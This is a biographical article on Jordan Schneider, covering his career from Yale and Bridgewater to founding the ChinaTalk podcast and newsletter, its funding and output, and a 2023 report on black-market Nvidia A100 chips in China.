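# Jordan Schneider: from macroeconomic analyst to founder of ChinaTalk

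## Yale, Bridgewater and the start of the podcast in Beijing, to 2019

Jordan Schneider is an American analyst and interviewer who founded ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter about China, technology and US-China relations. ChinaTalk now calls itself a "hybrid think tank and media outlet". Schneider is its editor-in-chief and, by his count, it had about five researchers in 2026. He started it under another name in 2017, in a student dormitory in Beijing, just after he arrived in China.

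Nearly all public information about the years before that comes from Schneider himself, mostly from interviews in which he discussed his career for a minute or two before turning to China. The dates are therefore approximate, except those for the podcast, because every episode is dated.

### Ancient history at Yale

Schneider studied history at Yale, in the class of 2013, with much of his time spent on Greece and Rome. In *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, a 2026 episode of the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Spillover*, Sebastian Mallaby asked him whether his Latin or Mandarin was more fluent. Schneider replied that he had only ten words of Latin left.

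Schneider's favourite teacher was Donald Kagan, a historian of ancient Greece who died in 2021. Schneider described Kagan's seminars in ChinaTalk's *2021 Year in Review* (2021). A course covered around thirty years of history. Each week two students wrote five-page papers on simple prompts, and the rest of the class read them. Kagan questioned the two writers for the first fifteen minutes, then called on others without warning and used their answers to steer the discussion. He tried to limit the class to fifteen, the number the Spartans preferred for a common meal, but more than twenty-five would crowd in.

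Schneider thought the subject helped put students on an equal footing with the professor. So few sources survive from ancient Greece that a student could read the relevant ones on a narrow topic in a week, along with a handful of modern scholars arguing about what they meant. After that, the professor could not fall back on facts the student hadn't seen. Kagan also said of his own field that a student could find out what there was to know just as well as the teacher.

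Schneider has remained convinced that political history isn't a game, because people's decisions changed what happened, and that working out how they made those decisions can be relevant to the present. He also still believes that reading sources without questioning them is a waste of time, since even Thucydides had an agenda and framed events to flatter the people and ideas he cherished.

Schneider's account may overstate the influence of Kagan's seminar. Schneider wrote it eight years after graduating, in a post that also recruited readers for a plan to train a few hundred people to decipher Chinese government documents, and the seminar was a convenient argument for the plan. Schneider also acknowledged that China poses the opposite problem from Sparta, because there is far too much text and hardly anyone learns how to read it. But the habit of going to the sources appears in Schneider's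 work well before 2021. The newsletter Schneider started in 2018 consisted largely of Chinese articles translated into English, so that readers could see the sources for themselves.

Schneider studied little about China at Yale. He took no Chinese language classes during his degree, and he told students there in November 2023, at a talk covered by the Yale Daily News, that he had not taken many classes in Chinese history. His first China class was with Stephen Roach, an economist on the Yale faculty. When Roach came on the podcast in 2023, Schneider called him "partially to blame for the entire ChinaTalk enterprise" in the episode notes, which My Podcast Data's *ChinaTalk* reproduces. In The Browser's *Browser Interviews*, recorded about 2021, Schneider also credited Jonathan Spence's *The Search for Modern China*, a history of the past four centuries, with getting him hooked.

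### Eurasia Group and Bridgewater

Between graduating from Yale in 2013 and moving to Beijing in 2017, Schneider worked at Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, and Bridgewater, a hedge fund. His published biographies don't give dates for either job, but Eurasia Group probably came first. Schneider told The Browser that he worked first as a policy analyst and later as a macroeconomic analyst, which fits that order. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, a think tank that gave him a non-resident fellowship, lists his earlier employers as Kuaishou, Bridgewater and Eurasia Group, apparently with the most recent first.

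At Eurasia Group, Schneider worked for David F. Gordon, who had been director of policy planning at the State Department under Condoleezza Rice and acting chairman of the National Intelligence Council, which writes the US intelligence agencies' joint assessments. Schneider had Gordon on the podcast in November 2020 to talk about Joe Biden's foreign policy, and introduced him as the person who had taught him the most about American politics. An earlier boss, Kevin Xu, who once worked in the Obama White House and the Commerce Department, supervised Schneider as an intern around 2011, in what Schneider called an entirely different context. The two met again years later because both were writing newsletters about Chinese technology.

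Schneider worked at Bridgewater before he studied in China, though accounts of his career tend to misplace the job. He told Mallaby that by 2017 he was "sick of Bridgewater" and looking for someone to send him to Asia. Mallaby had introduced him as someone who did history at Yale, studied in China and went to Bridgewater, which suggests that the hedge fund hired him as a China specialist. The Yale Daily News wrote that he made his living as a research analyst at Bridgewater before he could work full time as a journalist, which leaves out several years and at least two employers.

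Schneider was a generalist at Bridgewater who spoke no Chinese and, by his own account, knew very little about China. He told The Browser that the two jobs gave him a sense of how important China was, and that he "felt very silly" writing about US-China relations without knowing anything about the country. This account is easier to believe because it is unflattering to him as an analyst.

### Peking University

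Schneider has given two slightly different accounts of his move to Beijing. In the Browser interview, he said he wanted to go to China because it was the most adventurous thing he could think of, and luckily a master's programme at Peking University accepted him. In the later conversation with Mallaby, he said he wanted to go to Asia, "like broadly", and applied to every fellowship he could find on the internet, in something like ten countries. The only one that offered him free graduate school was Yenching Academy, a master's programme at Peking University.

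The two accounts are compatible, but they differ in how deliberate they make the choice seem. The Mallaby version is more specific and attributes more to luck. In that version, a grant from another country might well have led Schneider to make a podcast about somewhere else. The money mattered in both versions. Schneider's biographies list the resulting degree as a master's in economics.

Schneider learned Mandarin by joining clubs where he expected to be the only foreigner, or one of very few, so that conversations wouldn't switch to English. He joined the badminton team, the Chinese painting club and a group staging the musical *Hamilton*. He had never sung before, but the group needed someone who could rap. The show took a year of weekend rehearsals and involved about fifty people, including set designers from Renmin University and two actresses from Tsinghua. Schneider believes it was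 the first production of *Hamilton* in mainland China.

For a long time Schneider understood perhaps 40% of the Chinese spoken around him. He told The Browser that this was painful and awkward but that it worked, because each small improvement made him keener to put himself in the next difficult situation. It gave him only a working command of the language. At the end of 2021, more than four years after arriving in Beijing, he thought his Chinese was borderline for hosting an interview and that he would need a co-host who spoke and understood it better.

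### ChinaEconTalk

Schneider started the podcast within weeks of reaching Beijing, if he arrived for the start of the autumn term. In January 2025 ChinaTalk described its beginnings as "a grad school project launched from a PKU dorm" (PKU is Peking University). The first episode, *Scott Kennedy on Innovation in China* (Schneider, 2017), came out on 21 September 2017 and ran for less than 24 minutes. Three days later Schneider released a conversation with Andrew Polk, an analyst of the Chinese economy, about the Communist Party's coming 19th congress.

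He called the show ChinaEconTalk, later shortening the name to ChinaTalk. He modelled it on *EconTalk*, the economist Russ Roberts's weekly interview programme, which had broadened over the years from economics to almost anything that interested Roberts. Schneider had Roberts on as a guest in March 2019 and told listeners that the episode would include little or nothing about China.

In the early episodes, Schneider seems to have been teaching himself about China. Metacast's *ChinaTalk* (2018), a podcast app's listing of the show, has seventeen episodes between that September and the middle of April 2018. Cynthia Estlund of New York University talked about Chinese labour, and Julian Gewirtz of Harvard about the Western economists who advised China's reformers in the 1980s. Peter Lorentzen used game theory to explain how the Party responds to protests. Other episodes covered dockless bicycles,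 online finance, video games, the rustbelt of the north-east and a Ming dynasty collection of stories about swindlers.

Some of these were prominent guests for a student's podcast. Barry Eichengreen, the Berkeley economist, discussed the history of global currencies, and the Yale law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro discussed how world orders change. Several guests had a new book or report to talk about, which is probably a large part of why they agreed to appear. Schneider has said that for years he found guests by browsing the websites of academic presses and searching Amazon for recent books on China. He told Yale students in 2023 that they could send a cold email to anyone, as long as they had a better excuse than wanting to pick the person's brain about a career, and his podcast gave him a very good one.

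He also told them that in 2017 or 2018 he could still talk about trade policy with Chinese academics, but that by 2023 it had become basically impossible to get people living in mainland China onto the show. The later difficulty is well supported. He counted only one mainland-based guest in all of 2021, after several academics had agreed to appear and then backed out. The earlier access is harder to see in the episode list. The closest match is Henry Gao, who taught law in Singapore and also held a chair in Shanghai. In April 2018 he discussed how China had learned to use World Trade Organization rules. The early mainland guests were more often from business, like Max Zhou, who had just left the bicycle-sharing company Mobike. Schneider may have been thinking of conversations that he never published.

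In the spring of 2018, Schneider's podcast turned to the trade war that the Trump administration was starting with China. Metacast's *ChinaTalk* listing for the following months includes several guests on the subject. One explained what annoyed American officials about Made in China 2025, Beijing's plan for advanced manufacturing. Chris Balding, a professor in Shenzhen, supported a hard line on Chinese economic policy but thought Donald Trump was carrying it out badly. Ma Tianjie, who wrote a blog on Chinese public opinion, described reactions that ranged from nationalists calling for Maoist self-sufficiency to liberals thanking Trump for pushing China to open its markets. The show then released no episodes for three months.

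### The Sinica network and the newsletter

The podcast returned with the backing of SupChina, a media company that was adding programmes to its group of China podcasts built around *Sinica*, a long-running interview show. SupChina later became The China Project, whose *Podcasts* page lists a weekly technology show and a business brief made with the Chinese magazine Caixin.

ChinaEconTalk probably agreed to join the network in the summer of 2018. In his notes to an August episode on Chinese data privacy law, preserved by Play Podcasts, Schneider wrote that the show had "recently joined". The date usually given is October 2018, when the Sinica Podcast announced the new member to its listeners and ran one of ChinaEconTalk's episodes as an introduction.

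The episode they chose was about artificial intelligence, the first in the show's list with AI in its title. The guest was Jeff Ding, a Rhodes scholar who had written a paper called "Deciphering China's AI Dream" and who translated Chinese writing about AI in a newsletter, *ChinAI*. Ding and Schneider compared China's position in AI with the rest of the world's. They also discussed how closely Chinese technology companies' plans were tied to government targets, AI's possible military uses, and the ethics of its use by the police. A month later Matt Sheehan, a researcher on Chinese technology at the think tank MacroPolo, came on to talk about Google's history in China, and Schneider again asked how Chinese AI compared.

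Schneider began publishing much more regularly around the time he joined the network. He had published nothing between mid-May and mid-August, and nothing in September. From the Ding episode on 3 October to mid-December he put out ten shows, and he kept up a nearly weekly pace through the following spring. The change may have been due to Sinica's editors, a bigger audience or simply having more time.

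The newsletter followed in December. In *ChinaEconTalk Inaugural Issue*, Huang and Schneider promised a weekly look at what the Chinese-language press was writing about business, technology and the economy, and asked readers to send in articles worth translating. The lead translation was about the telecoms company Huawei. Canadian police had arrested the company's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, that month at the request of the United States.

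Schneider and his co-writer Huang Sizhuo chose articles that Chinese readers were already sharing and translated them into English. A biography from his Beijing years at DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, describes the product as weekly translations of technology articles trending on WeChat, the messaging app on which much of China reads its news. In a later issue, *How Amazon Lost in China*, Schneider gave the range as technology, business and political economy.

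Ding's *ChinAI* was doing much the same thing for AI, and Schneider later called it one of the earliest newsletters about China on Substack, the platform they both used. The format appealed because English-speaking readers who wanted to know why Amazon had failed in China could find plenty of American explanations but very few Chinese ones. Translation also suited someone fifteen months into serious study of the language, because a translator can stop to look up a word or ask a co-writer more easily than an interviewer can.

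Choosing articles by popularity has a drawback, though, because an article can get past the censors and trend on WeChat without being accurate. The newsletter usefully showed readers what Chinese professionals were reading about their own industries, but readers still needed other evidence about the industries themselves.

In March 2019, Schneider received a grant from Emergent Ventures, a programme run by the economist Tyler Cowen that funds individuals' projects. *The third cohort of Emergent Ventures recipients*, a post on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, lists Schneider first among eleven winners. The grant was for newsletter, podcast and other writing "explaining the rise of Chinese tech and its global ramifications". The post gives no amounts. Schneider has said that through the fellowship he met people who had written whole books in instalments on Substack, which made the idea of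 a book less frightening.

### Kuaishou

Schneider also worked in Beijing for Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company whose app is called Kwai abroad. The Yale Daily News reports that he went to China for graduate study and the Kuaishou job, and his biography at the Foreign Policy Research Institute also lists the company. Neither source gives dates or a job title, and the current biography on ChinaTalk's website doesn't mention Kuaishou.

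Schneider had already discussed some of the awkward questions about such a job on his podcast, ChinaEconTalk. In April 2018 he interviewed Lorand Laskai, a think-tank researcher, about Bytedance, the owner of TikTok and Kuaishou's larger rival. They discussed why the heads of successful Chinese content companies had been forced to apologize publicly, and what moral calculations a foreigner makes when deciding whether to work for such a company. Later episodes covered how politics and culture hinder Chinese firms' expansion overseas, and why Chinese apps were suddenly doing so well in India. In April 2019 Schneider interviewed two of the people behind a campaign by Chinese programmers against exploitative working conditions.

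Kuaishou had good reason to want foreign staff at the time. According to TechNode's *Douyin rival Kuaishou refocuses overseas, Brazil DAU surges to 3 million* (2019), China's short-video market was filling up, and both Kuaishou and Bytedance were looking for growth in countries with less competition. Bytedance was well ahead because of TikTok. Kuaishou had recently restarted its push abroad. Kwai had many openings for engineers, designers, product staff and content reviewers, and more than three million people in Brazil were using the app every day.

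That was in September 2019, and Schneider's own time at the company seems to have ended around then. In early 2021, in ChinaTalk's *Rhodium's Dan Rosen on Hiring Me, 30 Years of China-Watching, Decoupling, Debt*, he said he had been working full time on the podcast and newsletter for nearly a year and a half, which puts the start around autumn 2019. He stayed in Beijing until the pandemic and then moved back to the United States.

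## Lawfare, CNAS and Rhodium Group, 2020 to 2022

Schneider was on holiday in Malaysia for the Lunar New Year when the coronavirus outbreak in Wuhan became a national emergency, and he cancelled his flight back to Beijing. In early February 2020, he wrote in his newsletter issue *Outraged by the Outbreak* that he had taken a $100 flight to southern Japan, where the drugstores still had masks. He apologised for the issue being late, explaining that he had been without a computer until two days earlier. He still introduced himself as "Beijing-based". He has said that he eventually had to return to the United States.

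He had already left Kuaishou, so the podcast and newsletter were his only regular work. He later thanked subscribers for helping him, along with occasional consulting projects, through what was "professionally a very fallow 2020". The podcast earned little, according to his episode notes from that summer, which Metacast reproduces. An interview in July about a book on the trade war took ten hours of reading, two of writing a script, one of recording and four of editing. Donations came to about $50 an episode, or roughly $3 an hour. In August he put the figure at $4 an hour. Around the same time he asked listeners whether they knew of any jobs, and in one set of notes he invited them to offer him "gainful employment". Late in the year he wrote in ChinaTalk's notes that he hadn't sold an advertisement since January.

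Yet he kept up nearly one episode a week and reached his hundredth in August. In the spring he made three episodes in a new format, "Coronastories", in which friends in Shanghai, Beijing, Hong Kong and elsewhere described living through the outbreak. He borrowed the style from Gushi FM, a Chinese podcast of ordinary people's stories.

### A new name and a new home

The podcast changed its name and left SupChina's Sinica network at about the same time, probably during a five-week break in early 2020. In Metacast's listing, the notes for the episode of 31 January still use the name ChinaEconTalk, and one more episode followed on 5 February. The next, on 13 March, was an interview with Ryan Manuel, a consultant on Chinese policy, about how relations between Beijing and local governments had shaped the response to the virus. In *‘Let America Degenerate on Its Own’*, a ChinaTalk newsletter from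 later that month, Schneider called the interview his first show at "my new home at Lawfare". He used the name ChinaTalk throughout, although a discount link at the bottom still had "chinaecontalk" in its address.

Schneider doesn't explain in the newsletter why he left the network, but there is no sign of a quarrel. The newsletter's main item was a translation by Schneider and Dev Lewis that had first appeared on SupChina. In the article, Zhang Feng, a professor in Hunan, urged Chinese diplomats to stop spreading the theory that American soldiers had brought the virus to Wuhan. Zhang thought that copying Donald Trump's habits would only damage China's standing. The article had more than 100,000 views before it disappeared from the Chinese internet.

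Lawfare is a website on national security law and policy, published by the Lawfare Institute in cooperation with the Brookings Institution. The earliest ChinaTalk episode with a dated page on the site is *Sinocism's Bill Bishop on the Politics of Coronavirus* (Schneider, 2020), from 26 March. Bishop, who writes a newsletter on Chinese politics, opened by congratulating Schneider on "becoming published by Lawfare" (Schneider's transcript, *Sinocism's Bill Bishop on the Politics of the Coronavirus*).

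Lawfare's page for ChinaTalk describes Schneider as "one of our contributors" and says that Lawfare "exercises no editorial control over this podcast". Schneider chose the guests and topics, and Lawfare distributed the episodes to people who followed national security. If Lawfare paid him anything, he left it out of his calculations of hourly earnings. His Lawfare biography, *Jordan Schneider*, lists his former employers and says that his Chinese landscape paintings "show promise".

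Lawfare also ran some of his interviews on its main podcast. In June 2020 it ran *Evan Osnos on Tiananmen and Lafayette* (Patja, Schneider and Osnos, 2020) and called ChinaTalk "the newest member of the Lawfare Podcast family". Osnos, a writer at The New Yorker, compared the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre with the clearing of protesters from Lafayette Square in Washington. Another episode, *China-Australia Relations and What the U.S. Should Do About It*, combined Schneider's interviews with a former Australian official and with Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator. Cutler assessed a set of proposals by Schneider and the Australian for helping Australia.

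On 28 September 2020, Schneider was a guest on Lawfare's *TikTok, WeChat and Trump*. Trump had threatened to remove both apps from American app stores, a court had issued a preliminary injunction, and a deal to sell TikTok had emerged. Benjamin Wittes asked Schneider and Bobby Chesney, a University of Texas law professor and co-founder of Lawfare, whether the apps were a real threat and whether the deal would work. Schneider had worked at one of TikTok's Chinese rivals, and that November he mentioned on his own show that India had banned the app he used to work on.

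The republishing seems to have stopped without any announcement from either side. In June 2026, the newest episode on Lawfare's page was still an interview with the writer Dan Wang about his book *Breakneck*. ChinaTalk's *Dan Wang on Modern China* (2025) dates the interview to 28 August 2025. Schneider was still releasing several ChinaTalk episodes a week in August 2026. Lawfare still stated on its page that it was "pleased to share" the show.

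### The think tank and the hard sell

By November 2020 Schneider also had a fellowship at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In ChinaTalk's *Biden's China Policy + Tweets of the Week*, published just after the presidential election, he called CNAS "my think tank". It is unclear when the fellowship began, but he had known people there for at least a year. In September 2019 he recorded a live episode in Washington with Martijn Rasser of the CNAS technology programme, and in April 2020 he interviewed three people about a CNAS report on defence innovation with America's allies.

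He is an adjunct fellow at CNAS, affiliated with the think tank but with his main job elsewhere. The recent work CNAS lists under his name is mostly writing and broadcasting he might well have done without the title. CNAS's *Jordan Schneider* includes an article on Trump's crackdown on foreign students, a discussion of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, and a ChinaTalk episode with Tim Fist about building chips and data centres for AI in America. CNAS also reposts some of his press quotations, including a comment to Bloomberg by Schneider (2024) on export controls, the rules limiting which chips and chipmaking tools can be sold to China.

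CNAS still listed him as a fellow in its Technology and National Security Program in June 2026. It also called him proficient in Chinese, a higher rating than he gives himself. CNAS doesn't mention his non-resident fellowship at the Foreign Policy Research Institute.

As a CNAS fellow, Schneider sometimes interviewed the people who ran the think tank. In 2021 his guests included Richard Fontaine, its president, and Michèle Flournoy, its co-founder and new board chair. In Flournoy's case, he disclosed the connection in ChinaTalk's notes, describing CNAS as "where I'm a fellow".

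At the end of 2020, Schneider most wanted a government job. He told readers in the November newsletter that he had hoped to work on foreign policy since about middle school. He had looked for a position late in the Obama administration but felt awkward about it, because Washington was full of clever young people who had read a lot. He explained what had changed with a sports statistic, "value over replacement player", which measures how much better someone is than the average alternative. He thought his own score had been unimpressive four years earlier. Since then he had worked in Chinese technology, and few people his age understood both that industry and the tools of American power.

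He felt "comfortable making the hard sell" and named the offices where he might be useful, including the State Department, the Treasury, the White House science office and the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls.

The same newsletter carried his interview with David F. Gordon, who expected Joe Biden to keep much of Trump's policy on Chinese technology. Schneider thought America needed enough of a sense of competition to spend money on science and perhaps accept some costs to its own factories for the sake of its allies. He feared that a democracy couldn't generate that without falling into the mentality of 1962, and he pointed to racial slurs and attacks in the street as signs of how much worse things could get.

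### A job at Rhodium Group

Schneider's job offer came from the private sector. In the autumn of 2020, Dan Rosen, the founding partner of Rhodium Group and head of its China team, noticed that "half my team was on your show". He got in touch to find out what this "little empire" was, and concluded that Schneider suited a role the firm had long been considering. They announced the hiring in a joint episode, which Lawfare published on 23 March 2021 as *Rhodium's Dan Rosen on Hiring Me, 30 Years of China-Watching, Decoupling* (Schneider, 2021).

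Rhodium is a for-profit research firm that sells economic analysis to companies, investors and governments, and publishes policy work with think tanks. Its strength was combining macroeconomic analysis with detailed knowledge of particular industries, but Rosen said in the ChinaTalk transcript that it couldn't yet do this for technology. The firm needed people who understood technical disputes well enough to work out which side was right.

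This was the first of Schneider's jobs to fit the label "China analyst", though he found such labels close to useless. He said that "China Tech Analyst" could mean a million different things, and that nobody would think of hiring an "America Technology Analyst". He and Rosen were still deciding what he should cover, and they asked potential clients to send questions. UNAM's *Jordan Schneider*, a biography from those years on the website of Mexico's national university, gives his title as senior analyst. He covered China's technological rise, its technology relations with the United States and the effect of Chinese technology policy on the wider economy.

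Schneider had been reluctant to take any position that required him to close ChinaTalk. Under the arrangement with Rhodium, he kept ownership of the podcast and newsletter, which remained editorially independent of the firm. He would work on them on "nights and weekends". Rosen supported this but doubted that anyone could maintain the same quality alongside a full-time job, and warned that "something's got to give". Subscribers' money would now go to young contributors and editing help.

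Schneider also told listeners to expect more Rhodium analysts on the show, saying he liked their work and Rosen wasn't making him invite them. His explanation is fairly credible, since he had invited many of them before he had any reason to please the firm. But his ownership of the show can't entirely rule out Rosen's influence when his salary depends on a guest. In July 2021 Rosen and Jude Blanchette of the Center for Strategic and International Studies came on to discuss whether Xi Jinping was a failed reformer. Schneider later picked the episode as one of his favourites of the year.

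### What "full time" meant

Schneider opened the episode with Rosen by saying that after working full time on ChinaTalk for nearly a year and a half, he had "finally found a full-time job". That seems to conflict with the usual account that he went full time on ChinaTalk only in 2023.

The most likely explanation is that the two dates mark different things. From late 2019 to early 2021 ChinaTalk took up most of his working time, but it didn't support him, and for much of that period he was looking for something else. He told Rosen that putting so many hours into "so unlucrative a project" wasn't sustainable. The later date is when ChinaTalk became his livelihood. What he wrote in December 2021 supports this reading. He said he had "started working full-time this year", and he could only have meant at Rhodium. He had earned $4 an hour the year before, so he evidently used the phrase to mean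 a salaried job.

### Labs over fabs

Schneider wrote mostly about chips in 2021. He produced a three-part series, "Labs over Fabs", with the technology writer Danny Crichton and the historian Chris Miller, who published *Chip War* the following year. Congress was preparing to spend heavily on the American chip industry. The series put research ahead of chip factories, or fabs, and looked at research funding, talent and open-source technology as ways to rebuild the industry.

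*China's Chip Industry*, a note he wrote at Rhodium Group around the same time, makes the clearest case for research. It argues that the subsidies then on offer for modernising American factories, up to $3 billion for firms, matter less in the medium term than the tens of billions proposed for basic and applied research. China was already spending heavily on manufacturing, and a breakthrough in materials or chip packaging might let it compete on more equal terms. The United States was more likely to produce such a breakthrough because its universities and laboratories could make better use of the money, and American companies would then have a head start in adapting to it.

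Schneider made the same argument on the podcast. In July 2021, he and Jan-Peter Kleinhans, a German policy researcher, co-hosted an episode on RISC-V, a set of basic processor instructions that anyone can use without a licence. Schneider's summary of Kleinhans's recent report, preserved on Metacast, was that it would be "dumb for Europe to drop billions on some shiny new fabs".

One difficulty with the argument is that research takes years to pay off and does nothing about the world's dependence on factories in Taiwan, which was a major reason governments wanted fabs at home. Another is that China can also use open-source designs. The Rhodium note acknowledges that these designs could one day lower the barriers for Chinese firms, though it suggests this might take decades.

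Most of the note is about why Chinese firms would struggle. In 2015 Beijing had set a target of making 70% of the chips used in China. The share had risen from 10% to only 16% in five years, and the research firm IC Insights expected it to reach 19.4% by 2025. Local officials under pressure to support national plans were investing in an industry they didn't understand, so the money went to whoever made the most persuasive pitch. Forcing factories to use inferior Chinese equipment could make things worse, because more of the chips on each wafer would be faulty and the state would have to cover the losses.

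The note suggests that 2021 might be the high point of China's competitiveness in making the most advanced chips. The market-share figures are weak support for this, since they cover all chips and most chips aren't advanced. The note's more interesting prediction is that Washington might find it easier to persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Equipment makers had recently expected their growth to come from China, but Taiwanese, Korean and American manufacturers were now each planning to invest $20 billion to $30 billion a year, which would give the equipment makers plenty of other customers.

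Schneider's newsletter and his day job drew on some of the same material. His favourite translation of the year was about HSMC, a chip company in Wuhan whose founders had little education but convinced a district government to back a factory. They hired a famous engineer from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and obtained an advanced machine from the Dutch supplier ASML before the project collapsed. HSMC is also the first example of China's problems in the Rhodium note. Schneider also wrote with Terry Daly about how Beijing could retaliate over chips, and was working with the researcher Hassan Khan on a policy paper about semiconductor research, due in January 2022.

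### Ten thousand downloads

In ChinaTalk's review of the year at the end of 2021, Schneider wrote that a typical episode had about 10,000 downloads and earned $100 from automatically inserted advertisements, or about $500 a month for five episodes. The audience was too small for the big podcast advertisers, and smaller companies that might be interested, such as language schools, took too much time to recruit and chase for payment.

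Listenership had also been largely flat all year. Schneider thought this was because people find podcasts by looking for them, whereas YouTube and Twitter show things to people who weren't looking. A good episode therefore pleased the existing audience without adding much to it. Some YouTube videos he considered only serviceable, about the failing property developer Evergrande, had drawn twenty times the audience of his interview with Rhodium's Logan Wright.

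He also blamed a less developed advertising market, but his own figures don't fully support this. He estimated that a YouTube video with 100,000 views could earn him $1,000, or $10 per thousand views, and ChinaTalk was already getting $10 per thousand downloads. His problem was the size of the audience. He talked to several successful YouTubers about switching and learned that they spent at least twice as long editing as researching and writing. He decided he didn't want to make that kind of show.

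Voluntary payments from readers and listeners made up the difference. The money paid for a part-time editor, Callan Quinn, and fees of at least $100 for each guest column. Schneider no longer had to live on it because he had a salary from Rhodium. He admitted that he had written less for the newsletter since taking the job and hoped to write more in 2022. That year he published an essay on war between the United States and China.

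### Documents instead of guests

Schneider's only mainland guest in 2021 was Aizhe of Gushi FM, the podcast he had imitated the year before. Most Chinese academics he wrote to didn't answer, and some accepted and then backed out. He had left China by then, which probably made it harder to get guests, but distance doesn't explain the withdrawals. He wondered whether musicians, curators or public intellectuals might be more willing, and whether recording in Chinese would make people more comfortable.

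Even if people in China wouldn't talk, outsiders could still read what the state published. Schneider thought they had far more open material on the Chinese government than they had ever had on the Soviet Union. He estimated that perhaps two dozen people outside the intelligence agencies could decipher it and took part in the public debate in English. Nearly all of those he had spoken to were more or less self-taught. He blamed incentives, saying that universities rewarded statistical work over close reading, think tanks rarely hired people for their command of bureaucratic Chinese, and intelligence analysts often didn't get the time to learn.

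His plan to train a few hundred more included something like Genius, the website where users annotate song lyrics line by line, but for Communist Party texts. He could use it himself for a book he was thinking of writing on how Chinese technology policy had evolved since the economic reforms began in the late 1970s. At that stage the plan consisted of a form for interested readers and a request for money, teachers and an institution to host it.

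## Running ChinaTalk full time, 2023 to 2026

In ChinaTalk's review of 2023, Schneider called it his first year on the project full time, after six years of "nights and weekends". But that summer he was still describing himself as part time while seeking money on Manifund, a website where donors fund small projects and discuss them in public. In his application, *Support for Deep Coverage of China and AI*, he wrote that he had held a full-time job until 2023, presumably the one at Rhodium, and had since lived mainly on consulting.

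ChinaTalk ran on $35,000 a year. Schneider had a part-time head of operations and two part-time editors, Nicholas Welch and Irene Zhang, who each worked about five hours a week. So "full time" seems to have meant that he no longer had an employer. At the end of the year, paid subscriptions still didn't cover one salary. That November, according to the Yale Daily News, he told students that the best way to write about Chinese technology was to earn a living from something other than writing.

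Schneider asked Manifund's donors for $150,000 to replace his consulting income and hire a fellow for a year to write about China and AI safety. Joel Becker, a listener with a grant budget from Manifund, was keen but found the proposal unfocused. He wondered how the best English-language coverage of China could cost so little. He also asked why Schneider wasn't in an important government job if he really advised senior officials. Schneider had been trying to get such a job less than three years earlier.

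A phone call settled most of this. Becker also consulted two people, one of them a China expert who had once been mildly sceptical of Schneider's technical knowledge, and both were in favour. Becker then called ChinaTalk perhaps the best grant opportunity on Manifund to date and offered $10,000. With a later offer of $5,000, Becker reported having become "more bearish" but gave little explanation. The donations listed on Schneider's Manifund page total $37,567, about a quarter of what he had asked for, and include a single gift of $20,000 in 2024.

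### Five books or an emergency

Schneider published more than eighty episodes and 145 newsletters in 2023. He chose subjects based on his interests, and in his review he thanked the audience for staying while he moved from economics to Chinese politics and then to technology.

For his most ambitious interviews, he might read five books to prepare for an hour and a half of conversation, a method he associated with the interviewers Dwarkesh Patel and Tyler Cowen. His favourite guest of 2023 was Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that works for the US government. When Schneider began to wrap up after an hour, Matheny told him he had set aside two. They talked about how to build a culture of research, risks to human survival and what people can learn from art about national security.

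That year he also interviewed serving officials for the first time. He needed a few attempts before he stopped "cosplaying as a beat reporter". For his interviews with Mike Gallagher, then a congressman, and Kurt Campbell, then a White House official, he read their scholarly writing and asked them about the institutions they worked in.

He recorded "emergency pods" when news broke. He thought the best one of 2023 was with the chip analysts Dylan Patel and Doug O'Laughlin, after Huawei surprised Washington with a Chinese-made chip more advanced than most people expected. With technical news, he could find a specialist and help translate what they were saying. He saw less point in rushing out an episode on a diplomatic visit, because anyone who followed the news would already understand it. He admitted making more emergency pods than he needed to, partly because his days were empty, and asked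 listeners whether they wanted fewer. He made ten in 2025, twice as many as in 2024, mostly about export controls and tariffs.

The plan to train hundreds of people to read Party documents continued on a smaller scale. By 2023 Schneider was gathering about fifty China analysts each month to discuss the texts. He had also held at least 150 calls in two years with students and people early in their careers.

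### Trying to buy a banned chip

In June 2023 Irene Zhang tried to buy an Nvidia A100 on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese app similar to Instagram. The A100 is a processor used to train AI models, and the United States had stopped Nvidia from selling it to China the previous autumn. Her account appeared on 30 June in *Black Market A100s and Twitter’s China Tech Connection* (Welch, 2023).

Zhang kept coming across a seller in Beijing, whom she called Chen, with 46 followers and dozens of posts offering graphics processors. Chen had nine A100s left at 56,000 yuan each, or about $7,730. The same chip sold for as much as 230,000 yuan on a second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. Zhang said she was helping someone who worked on AI video, and Chen recommended a cheaper gaming card instead, with a discount for ten. When she asked for proof that the A100s were real, Chen wouldn't discuss where they came from.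 They would arrive without labels or retail packaging, and Nvidia wouldn't provide customer service. Chen promised photographs, but Zhang was still waiting for them when she published.

She had therefore found an advertisement, which may have been fraudulent. The price is suspicious because Chen was offering a banned chip for less than the retail price, while Che and Deng of the *South China Morning Post* found a vendor charging $17,709 for an A100, well above the suggested retail price of about $10,000. Zhang's reading of the comment sections is more useful. The people looking for chips included hobbyists, computer science students, AI developers and cryptocurrency miners, and one compared buying chips to buying a house in Beijing around 2000.

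ChinaTalk's review of 2024 named this its scoop of the year, in a category for stories that the mainstream media had been slow to follow. The *Wall Street Journal* had written about small-scale smuggling a full year after Zhang, including a student in Singapore who carried six Nvidia chips to China. Zhang wasn't the first to cover the underground market, which her report credits Reuters with describing, but she added an attempt to buy an A100. The Reuters story she meant appears to be *Inside China's underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips*, carried by Inquirer Business, which mentions A100 listings on Xiaohongshu and two other Chinese apps. Some vendors in that story warned that refurbished chips were often passed off as A100s.

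Later evidence supports her broader point that restricted chips were getting through. The *Financial Times* found Chinese data centres renting out a server with eight A100s for $6 an hour, against about $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. TrendForce reported that industry sources thought the low price hinted at a healthy local supply. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, lists purchases found in Chinese government documents from July 2025 to January 2026. One is a contract for four A100s awarded by a state research academy for information technology.

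### A think tank with five people

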